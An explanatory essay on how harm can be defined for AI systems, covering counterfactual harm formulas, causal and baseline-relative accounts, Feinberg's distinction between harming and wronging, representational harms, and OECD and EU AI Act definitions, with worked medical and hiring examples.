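People who write software or laws need to settle on a definition of harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) found over 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the European Union's draft AI Act. They argue that automated systems need a formal definition because, unlike people, they have no informal understanding of harm.

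### A formula for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual comparative account into a quantity that a computer can calculate. They begin with a utility function U, which scores each outcome by how good it is for the person affected. They also choose a default action as the baseline, such as a placebo for a drug, or whatever doctors normally do for a medical decision.

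Let a be the action taken, x the relevant facts about the person beforehand, y the outcome, and ā the default action. The harm is then:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ under ā | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here y′ is an outcome that the default action might have produced. For each such outcome, we work out how much better off the person would have been, counting zero if she would have been no better off. We multiply this by the probability of that outcome, given everything that actually happened, and add up the results. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit. Before anyone acts, we can average h over the possible outcomes to get the expected harm.

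Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent. Half of that 40 per cent recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The table shows what happens to 100 patients, with no treatment as the default.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
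|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |
| Total survivors | 80 | 80 |

If living has a utility of 1 and dying 0, the expected harm of a treatment is the share of patients who die but would have lived without it. This is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The formula also gives 0.1 for treatment 2. When a patient dies after treatment 2, there is an even chance that he would have lived untreated, so h is 0.5. One patient in five dies, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

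Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so both improve on no treatment by 0.3. A program that compares only survival rates cannot distinguish them. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, and they want to give harm extra weight so that algorithms can reflect this preference.

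A patient who cares only about surviving has no reason to share the preference for treatment 1, since her chance is 80 per cent either way. Choosing treatment 1 spares ten people whom treatment 2 would have killed, but it also gives up ten people whom only treatment 2 would have saved. Justifying the preference therefore requires a further moral claim, that reasons not to harm are stronger than reasons to benefit. Many people believe this, but it does not follow from the formula.

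Expected harm is also hard to measure. Each patient in a trial either gets a treatment or does not, so nobody can observe both what happened to her and what would have happened otherwise. The figure of 0.1 assumes that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill those who would have recovered and those who would have died. If it killed only people who were going to die anyway, the expected harm would be 0, and if it killed only people who would have recovered, it would be 0.2. All these possibilities would produce the same survival rates in a trial, so doctors have to know something about how the treatment kills to choose between them.

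### Causes and a default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues adopt a different default. Instead of a default action, they use a default utility, which is the level of well-being that it is reasonable to take as normal in the situation. On their definition, an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for her than the default: u(o) < d.
2. The event, rather than some alternative event, caused this outcome rather than a better one: o rather than o′, where u(o) < u(o′).

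The second condition is contrastive: it always compares one event and its outcome with an alternative event and its outcome. To test it, we imagine the alternative event while keeping some of the other facts fixed. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we keep that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The same test applies to a military drone that mistakes a refugee camp for a rebel camp and bombs it shortly before the rebels would have killed everyone there.

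Under the first condition, Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Robin normally has no claim to expect any, so his default is to have none, and he has not fallen below it. But if Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddie, at the start of every season, it is plausible to set the default higher, and then keeping the clubs harms him. Similarly, leaving no tip harms an American waiter who depends on tips, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects them.

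Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a self-driving car approaching a stationary car on a motorway. The rules give the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over after a warning, but the car would hit the stationary one in eight. It steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, the crash would have injured him much more severely.

Let the utility be 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car, and let the default be 1. The first condition holds because 0.5 is less than 1. For the second, we hold fixed that Bob's car did not hit the other one and imagine that it did not steer into the fence. Bob would then have been unhurt, so steering into the fence harmed him. Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not actually have turned out worse. Doing nothing would have turned out worse, so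 steering into the fence was not strict harm, and the manufacturer can say that the car harmed Bob but was justified.

Bob disagrees, saying that with a warning he could have swerved round the stationary car and escaped injury. The manufacturer gave the car two options, to do nothing or to hit the fence, and Bob adds a third, to warn him. If he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him by hitting the fence rather than warning him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about which options belong in the comparison. It does not settle who is right, and Beckers and colleagues do not intend it to.

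They also object to the default action that Richens and colleagues use. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than her illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives a harm of zero, because it always assigns zero harm to the default action. But the drug obviously harmed her. Richens and colleagues could get the right answer by choosing a placebo as the default instead, but this would let us pick the default after seeing which answer it gives.

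### Three treatments in a circle

These examples mostly compare two options, but a clinic often has more. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) invented a case with three treatments for people who carry tuberculosis but are not yet ill. They ranked the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Option | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die within a year (1); 5/6 still carry the infection (4) | 3.5 |
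| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get tuberculosis that resists strong drugs (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get tuberculosis that resists weak drugs (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose the clinic switches to a new option whenever at least as many patients would do better with it as would do worse. Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. Trials cannot determine the exact share, for the reason given above. Weak antibiotics are also better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients. So the clinic moves from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients, so the clinic has to go back to no treatment.

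Sawant and Stensrud conclude that counterfactual harm is a poor guide to decisions. They prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers average utility, a definition that can never rank options in a circle. Here the three averages are equal, so the definition gives no reason to prefer any option.

They recognise that the circle depends on counting people and ignoring how much each person benefits or is harmed. A patient who recovers without side effects instead of with them counts for as much as one who survives instead of dying. Richens and colleagues' formula measures these amounts. By their theorem, if two options have the same expected utility, the expected benefit of switching between them equals the expected harm. Every pair of options in the tuberculosis case is therefore a tie, and the circle disappears.

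However, it disappears only if harm and benefit have equal weight. Suppose a patient's result with one option is independent of her result with another. Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics then brings an expected benefit of 0.83 steps on the scale and an expected harm of 0.83. A clinic that gives no treatment and counts harm double will score the switch at minus 0.83. A clinic that already gives strong antibiotics and uses the same weights will also score a switch to no treatment at minus 0.83, so both clinics will keep their present practice.

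The circle also depends on changing the baseline from no treatment in the first comparison to strong antibiotics in the second. Under the same assumption, this table shows the share of patients who would do worse with each option than with a fixed baseline.

| Baseline | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 42% | 69% |
| Strong antibiotics | 58% | 0% | 42% |
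| Weak antibiotics | 31% | 58% | 0% |

Each row ranks the options consistently, so fixing the baseline removes the circle even if we still count people. But the three rankings differ, and each puts its own baseline first, because nobody can be worse off under an option than under that same option.

People can disagree about utilities as well. Sawant and Stensrud show that if the outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics have the highest average and no treatment the lowest. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Both scales keep the original ranking of outcomes. Their proposal guarantees consistency once someone has chosen the numbers, but the result then depends on that choice, as it previously depended on the choice of baseline.

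Counting the people who are made worse off is still appealing, because an average can hide them. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) study programs that learn by trial and reward, and distinguish the harm rate (how many people do worse) from the harm value (how much they lose). In one example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but half of these decisions leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and halves the harm rate. Most of us would probably give up one point for that. Li and colleagues' method lets designers subtract a penalty for the harm rate, and requires them to choose the reference action that the program compares the others with.

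### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is no action. Daniel Immerman proposes that an action harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been if the agent had done nothing to her. On this account, the choking is a harm but what Batman does with the golf clubs is not. Risberg and Johansson (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that the account fails when someone does several things at once. It is also too lenient towards people who have taken on a duty. For example, a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown leaves her no worse off than if he had done nothing, so the account implies that he does not harm her.

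Standard practice is a more demanding baseline, but it is inadequate where the practice itself is poor. If no hospital in a region examines scans properly, a patient there who dies of an obvious tumour has received standard care, and so has not been harmed by this measure. The standard also changes. An error that counts as a harm while doctors read the scans may no longer count as one once every hospital has bought the same software, even though the patient dies in both cases.

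We could instead compare what happened with what the person was owed. Northcott's example of the unwatered plants shows the appeal of this. He goes away, a friend who has promised to water his plants forgets, and they die. The plants would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, but only the friend harmed him, because only the friend was supposed to water them. Northcott takes this as evidence that norms affect which alternative we have in mind when we talk about harm.

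If the baseline is what people are owed, though, we must know their rights before we can say whether anyone harmed them. "Do no harm" then requires a hospital only to do what it already owes its patients. Bradley and Hanna reject such moralised accounts because a falling boulder harms a person in the same way whether or not somebody pushed it. The objection is sound for broken bones but less decisive for missed benefits, where we seem unable to distinguish harms from mere disappointments without some idea of what people could expect.

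Alastair Norcross thinks that the context of a conversation determines which alternative an act is compared with, so the same act may count as a harm in one conversation and not in another. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him and argues that we can call some acts harmful without making this relative to context. In his reply, *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), Norcross grants that his view has some strange implications, including that a person could truthfully call an act harmful one day and truthfully deny it the next. That may be tolerable in conversation, but a court has to give one answer and needs a reason for choosing one baseline over another.

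Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind. A hospital uses a program that is more accurate than doctors at finding brain tumours on scans. The program misses a tumour that surgeons could have removed, and the patient dies. Her family says that a doctor would probably have found it. The hospital replies that using the program was the best policy, so we should compare her death only with what could have happened under that policy.

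Suppose that 100 patients have operable tumours, and that everyone whose tumour is found survives.

| | A doctor would find it | A doctor would miss it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program finds it | 88 | 7 | 95 |
| The program misses it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The woman who died was one of the two whose tumours a doctor would have found. She was no worse off than if she had not been scanned, but she would have lived if a doctor had read her scan. Whether she was worse off than she should have been depends on whether the hospital owed her the most accurate method it had or a human being's attention to her scan.

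The hospital's figures are a good defence of its decision to use the program, which saved seven people whom doctors would have missed and lost two whom they would have saved. But the figures do little to show that the hospital did not harm this patient. If following the best policy ruled out harm, the drug would not have harmed the woman with the allergic reaction either. The hospital would do better to argue, as the car's manufacturer does, that it harmed the patient but was justified. It can say this without admitting that it wronged her, since, as Joel Feinberg insisted, harming someone is different from wronging them.

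Even that defence holds only if the hospital had just two options. Like Bob, the family can propose a third. If a doctor had reread every scan the program cleared, the hospital would have found 97 of the 100 tumours, including hers. The hospital could reply that doctors' time is expensive and that most of the reread scans would show nothing. But it would then be defending its decision not to pay for a second reading, and the program's accuracy would not be enough to justify that decision.

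## Harms, wrongs and demeaning representations

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished harming someone from wronging them. A hospital relies on this distinction when it admits harming a patient but denies wronging her. Feinberg defined harm as "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest". A person has an interest in something if she is better or worse off depending on how it fares. Most people have many interests, such as their health, a tolerable environment and some freedom from interference. Feinberg's account is counterfactual, so it has the same difficulties with baselines as other counterfactual accounts.

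Feinberg classed unpleasant experiences such as a bad smell or a passing embarrassment as offences or hurts, which become harms only if they impede an interest. An insult that makes a pupil blush hurts her, and it also harms her if she stops going to school because of it.

To wrong someone is to treat them unjustly, usually by violating a right. A builder who puts up flimsy flats in an earthquake zone can wrong the residents, while an earthquake can only harm them. Someone who injures an attacker in self-defence harms the attacker without wronging him.

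### Four combinations

The first three examples in this table come from Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*.

| | Wrong | No wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | A hospital system's software gives Black patients too little extra care because it treats the cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness | A company has to cut jobs, and its software justifiably selects an employee, who loses his salary |
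| **No harm** | Hiring software rejects a qualified woman because of her race, but she disliked the company and happily takes a job elsewhere | A chatbot tells a novelist that her first chapter is dull, and she is annoyed for an afternoon |

The rejected applicant is the most disputable case. If she has an interest in not facing discrimination, the company set that interest back and therefore harmed her. Feinberg himself thought that wrongs without any harm were rare. But if every right comes with an interest in not having it violated, every wrong is a harm by definition, and we can no longer say that she lost nothing. It seems better to keep a separate category for wrongs without harm, because it lets us say that she has good reason to demand that the company change its software even though she has no lost salary to claim.

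Diberardino and colleagues also hold that the hospital software wronged white patients, including those who gained from it, because the system treated them unjustly too. That stretches the concept of being wronged, since a white patient who received extra care ahead of someone sicker would be objecting to the injustice on the other patient's behalf. Their claim is more plausible for Black patients whose care did not change, since they were relying on a system that discriminated against people like them.

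### What goes missing when harm is undefined

Diberardino and colleagues argue that most articles on algorithmic harm never define harm. The few that do usually cite Feinberg but drop his distinction between setbacks to interests and *wrongful* setbacks, and define harm as only the latter. One of their examples is Smuha's *Beyond the individual* (2021), an article on how European law should deal with AI. The criticism is a little hard on her, because Feinberg used the same narrow sense when he asked what the criminal law may forbid. He did not want the state to punish people for every setback they cause, such as taking customers from a rival by selling better bread. The narrow sense suits that question better than it suits a general study of what AI does to people.

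According to Diberardino and colleagues, people who merge the concepts of harm and wrong understate what companies owe. Wronging someone usually creates a duty to make amends, while harming someone does not always do so. Researchers also overlook harms that wrong nobody. Cancer-screening software that follows best practice will still miss some tumours and frighten some healthy people, and these patients need help even if nobody treated them unjustly. An auditor who looks only for damage will miss the wrong done to the rejected applicant.

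They use the distinction to set priorities for designers, who should first avoid wrongs, then reduce foreseeable systematic harms, and worry less about setbacks to unusual personal interests. If designers can reasonably expect a system to wrong people, they should not build it. This rule is too strict as stated, because any method of choosing among a million job applicants, even interviewing them all, will treat some of them unjustly. The rule is more convincing for a system that wrongs people when it works as intended, such as one that sorts applicants by race.

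Diberardino and colleagues also say that harm depends on context, which Johansson and Risberg deny. For example, a diagnosis without an explanation may harm a patient who has met prejudice from doctors before, and leave another patient unaffected. But this example shows only that the same act can affect two people differently, which Johansson and Risberg can accept. Context matters more clearly for wrongs. If a cook cuts her finger, we know she was harmed, but we can't say whether anyone wronged her until we know whether her employer kept a dangerous kitchen. Diberardino and colleagues therefore want designers to consult the people a system will affect. A designer who has always trusted doctors may not foresee that vaccine passports on phones could shut out people whose communities have good reason to distrust doctors.

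### Harm in European law and OECD policy

Regulators can reply that they need a broad term. An official who receives a report about an AI system often can't tell whether anyone was at fault, and she needs other countries to count the same kinds of event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up a definition for this purpose after reviewing over 30 standards and laws. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. The European Union's AI Act has a similar list for a "serious incident" (European Commission, *Article 3*).

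| | OECD: AI incident | AI Act: serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or harm to health | Death or serious harm to health |
| Infrastructure | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Rights | Violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Infringement of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights |
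| Other | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

The OECD calls all four items harms. The AI Act lists infringements of rights alongside injuries but does not call them harms. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but its list of definitions does not include harm. The Act refers elsewhere to risks that affect fundamental rights, so some violations of rights presumably count as harm, but a company that has to assess its risks must work this out for itself.

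The OECD's definition covers the woman the hiring software rejected, even though she lost nothing. Read literally, it also covers the justified layoff, because Perset and Aranda place financial harm under harm to property and do not require that anyone acted wrongly. A total that includes both cases is little use to a government that wants to know how many people need compensation or how many companies need to change their conduct.

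The regulators' reply is therefore a good argument for collecting reports of many kinds of event, but not for calling them all harms. A reporting form could have separate fields for who ended up worse off and who may have broken a duty. Officials could leave the second field blank until they knew more.

### From loans to labels

In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and two colleagues distinguished allocative harms from representational harms. A system causes allocative harm when it withholds a resource or opportunity, such as a loan. It causes representational harm when it depicts a social group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or leaves the group out. Perset and Aranda classify hate speech as a violation of rights, though many researchers would call it a representational harm.

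A person can suffer representational harm without allocative harm. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, imagine an applicant whom a program labels a credit risk but still rates as suitable for a loan. She gets the money, so she suffers no allocative harm, but the label may wrongly lead her to think less of herself.

Chien and Danks found that most definitions of representational harm refer to behaviour, such as demeaning language or discrimination. They think the harm itself is the damaging change in people's beliefs, feelings and attention, and that the behaviour is only evidence of it. For example, a man who keeps reading that nurses are women may never consider nursing. This fits Feinberg's account well, because having fewer careers to choose from can set back a person's interests, while a moment's irritation does not.

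Their account also makes representational harm an empirical matter. People don't believe everything they read, so an offensive sentence may change nobody's mind. Some unflattering associations are also unobjectionable. A model that links less education with lower creditworthiness may be describing the economy accurately, and a government could use that information to design better support. However, harm defined this way is hard to observe. Psychologists have scales for social anxiety and distress, but a company can't ask its users to fill one in after every conversation. Chien and Danks therefore expect that companies will often still have to infer psychological changes from behaviour.

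### What an output does and what it causes

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's behaviour from its effects, using a theory the philosopher J. L. Austin developed in the 1950s. When a diner says "Can you pass the salt?", she utters certain words in a certain order (the locutionary act) and in doing so makes a request (the illocutionary act). Her neighbour may then pass the salt, pass the pepper or throw the salt on the floor, and whatever happens as a result of her words is the perlocutionary effect.

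Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as illocutionary acts, things a system does in producing a text. The harm is a perlocutionary effect, which they call the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy. A social hierarchy is an arrangement of people or groups that gives some of them more power, status or opportunity than others. Their definitions are:

- **Stereotyping** presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike outsiders, and treats some characteristic as a mark of truly belonging. An example is the claim that gay men are not very masculine. Stereotypes can also be neutral or flattering.
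- **Demeaning** disempowers a group by presenting it as different from others, without treating any characteristic as a mark of belonging. An example is the claim that bisexual people are "messed up".
- **Erasure** disempowers a group by denying or playing down differences that matter socially. An example is the claim that bisexuality does not exist.

The separation helps in deciding what to measure. An earlier list of representational harms by the computer scientist Su Lin Blodgett included both stereotyping and a reduced ability to take part in public debate. Corvi and colleagues point out that reduced participation is an effect on people, so nobody can detect it by reading a system's outputs. Researchers would have to study those people over time.

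The same seems true of entrenchment. We can count the stereotyping sentences in a model's output, but whether they strengthen a hierarchy depends on who reads them and what those readers do. Corvi and colleagues say instead that entrenchment happens as soon as the system produces the output. On this view, the harm follows almost automatically from the act, the assumption Chien and Danks warn against.

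Some of the classifications are also contestable. Corvi and colleagues count arguing against special treatment for a group as erasure. Many people who argue this believe that fairness requires equal treatment, and would deny that their argument helps maintain a hierarchy. A developer who uses the definition should acknowledge that they are taking a side in that dispute.

### An output that nobody sees

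Suppose a shop's language model writes a product description that demeans an ethnic group, and a filter deletes it before anybody reads it. On Chien and Danks's account, the description causes no harm, because it changes nobody's beliefs or feelings.

Corvi and colleagues give grounds for two answers to whether a language model's sentence does harm if a filter deletes it before anyone reads it. If an output entrenches a hierarchy as soon as the system produces it, the sentence does harm before the filter deletes it. But they also hold that language models have no intentions, so what an output means depends on how a human reader takes it. Without a reader, the sentence demeans nobody and has no harmful effect. The second answer is more believable, since it is hard to see how a deleted sentence could strengthen a hierarchy.

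The sentence does not seem to wrong anyone either. If a clerk had written it and burned the paper, some philosophers would say that her contempt wronged the group, just as they think the woman at the Washington club would have wronged John Hope Franklin by her belief alone. But this argument applies only if someone feels contempt, and the model probably doesn't. The shop may have been careless to use an untested model. If so, it exposed people to a risk of insult every night, even when the model wrote nothing offensive. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly have led to an incident a "hazard", which describes the deleted sentence better than "harm" or "wrong".

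The answer changes if the text has an effect before anyone deletes it. Suppose a bank's model writes notes on loan applicants, and a second program uses the notes to set interest rates. One note describes an applicant's ethnic group as irresponsible. No human reads the note, but because of it she pays two percentage points more in interest. The bank has harmed and wronged her, and the harm is allocative. Corvi and colleagues' account would not count the note as demeaning, because no human read it, so an auditor who looked only for representational harm could miss the case.

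### Why practitioners could not use published measures

Researchers have published many datasets and tests for representational harm. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate systems built on language models, half of them at large technology companies. All 12 had encountered problems that stopped them from using published measures, and five said they had found none useful. No more than two of the 12 used the same measure.

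Many of the 12 practitioners could not tell what a test was supposed to measure, because its designers had not defined the concept. One examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in systems that detect hate speech, and found that many of the examples merely contained words about gender. Half of the practitioners were uncomfortable with public tests because a model might have seen the questions in training. All of them had rejected measures that did not fit their product. For instance, a dataset of stereotypes about race may contain none of the stereotypes that come up when people use a workplace assistant.

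Practitioners also faced obstacles unrelated to the quality of the tests. Security rules stopped some from sending customers' data to outside tools, and licences ruled out some datasets. Some had no time to search for a suitable test and wrote their own. Several put off measuring harms they did not know how to reduce, and some said their employers gave them little incentive to measure representational harm.

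One practitioner described ending up with a number and having to ask "when will this number become problematic?" Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers define their concepts, publish typical scores for comparison and explain what a score of 0.3 means compared with 0.8. These steps would make the number easier to interpret, but the threshold for a problematic score also depends on how much stereotyping damages people and what a company owes them, neither of which can be learned from testing outputs.

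These interviews cannot show how common the problems are. Harvey and colleagues got one interview from 73 unsolicited emails, and they suspect that people who had struggled with published measures were more willing to talk.

### Harm to groups and societies

A stereotype may have very little effect on each person who encounters it and still have a significant effect in total. Suppose the wording of job adverts makes each woman who reads them 0.1 percentage points less likely to apply. If a million women read the adverts, employers will receive about 1,000 fewer applications, but no woman could show that the wording stopped her from applying.

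Smuha would call this a collective harm if it were wrongful. She defines collective harm as the sum of the harms to a group's members, whereas societal harm sets back an interest of society that goes beyond that sum. Her main example is a police force that uses facial recognition biased against people of colour. The system harms an individual if it leads officers to discriminate against him, and the harms to everyone in his position add up to a collective harm. But people the system never scans also have an interest in living in a society that treats citizens equally. Smuha similarly argues that election manipulation harms democracy as well as the voters it targets, and that officials weaken the rule of law when they follow software they don't understand.

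These examples show that societal harm does not reduce to harm to the people a system processes, but it may still consist entirely of harm to individuals. Smuha describes the interest in an equal society as one that people share, whatever their colour, so each of them can suffer a setback to it. If courts became less trustworthy but nobody's life ever went worse in any respect, it would be hard to say what the harm was. Someone who values the rule of law for its own sake might say that something bad had still happened, but that could be a wrong or a loss of something valuable without being a harm to anyone.

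Smuha's practical argument holds despite this objection, because it applies even if societal harm consists entirely of small harms to individuals. Courts mostly wait for an individual to complain, and she gives three reasons why nobody may do so. People may not know what a system did to them, their own loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, or they may have consented in exchange for a service without considering the effect on others. Smuha points out that environmental law had the same problem with pollution, and proposes borrowing its remedies. These include public impact assessments, an agency that monitors effects over time, and a right to challenge official decisions without proving personal harm.

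Smuha's definition of harm as a wrongful setback fits poorly with this proposal. She says that societal harm often builds up from many separate uses of AI, each of which may be fairly harmless. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), similarly warns that European rules miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. If every employer uses a lawful and reasonable screening program, and together the programs shut some people out of work altogether, perhaps no employer has wronged anyone. By Smuha's definition there would then be no societal harm, even though her remedies are best suited to this kind of case. Feinberg's broader sense of harm would include this case.

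When Smuha wrote in 2021, the draft AI Act dealt almost entirely with harm to individuals. The final text defines "systemic risk" to include negative effects on "the society as a whole", and another definition mentions harm to "the collective interests of individuals". But according to the European Commission's page, systemic risk covers only dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models, so it would not apply to the employers' screening programs if they ran on simpler ones. The other definition requires an infringement of EU law, and those employers have not broken any.
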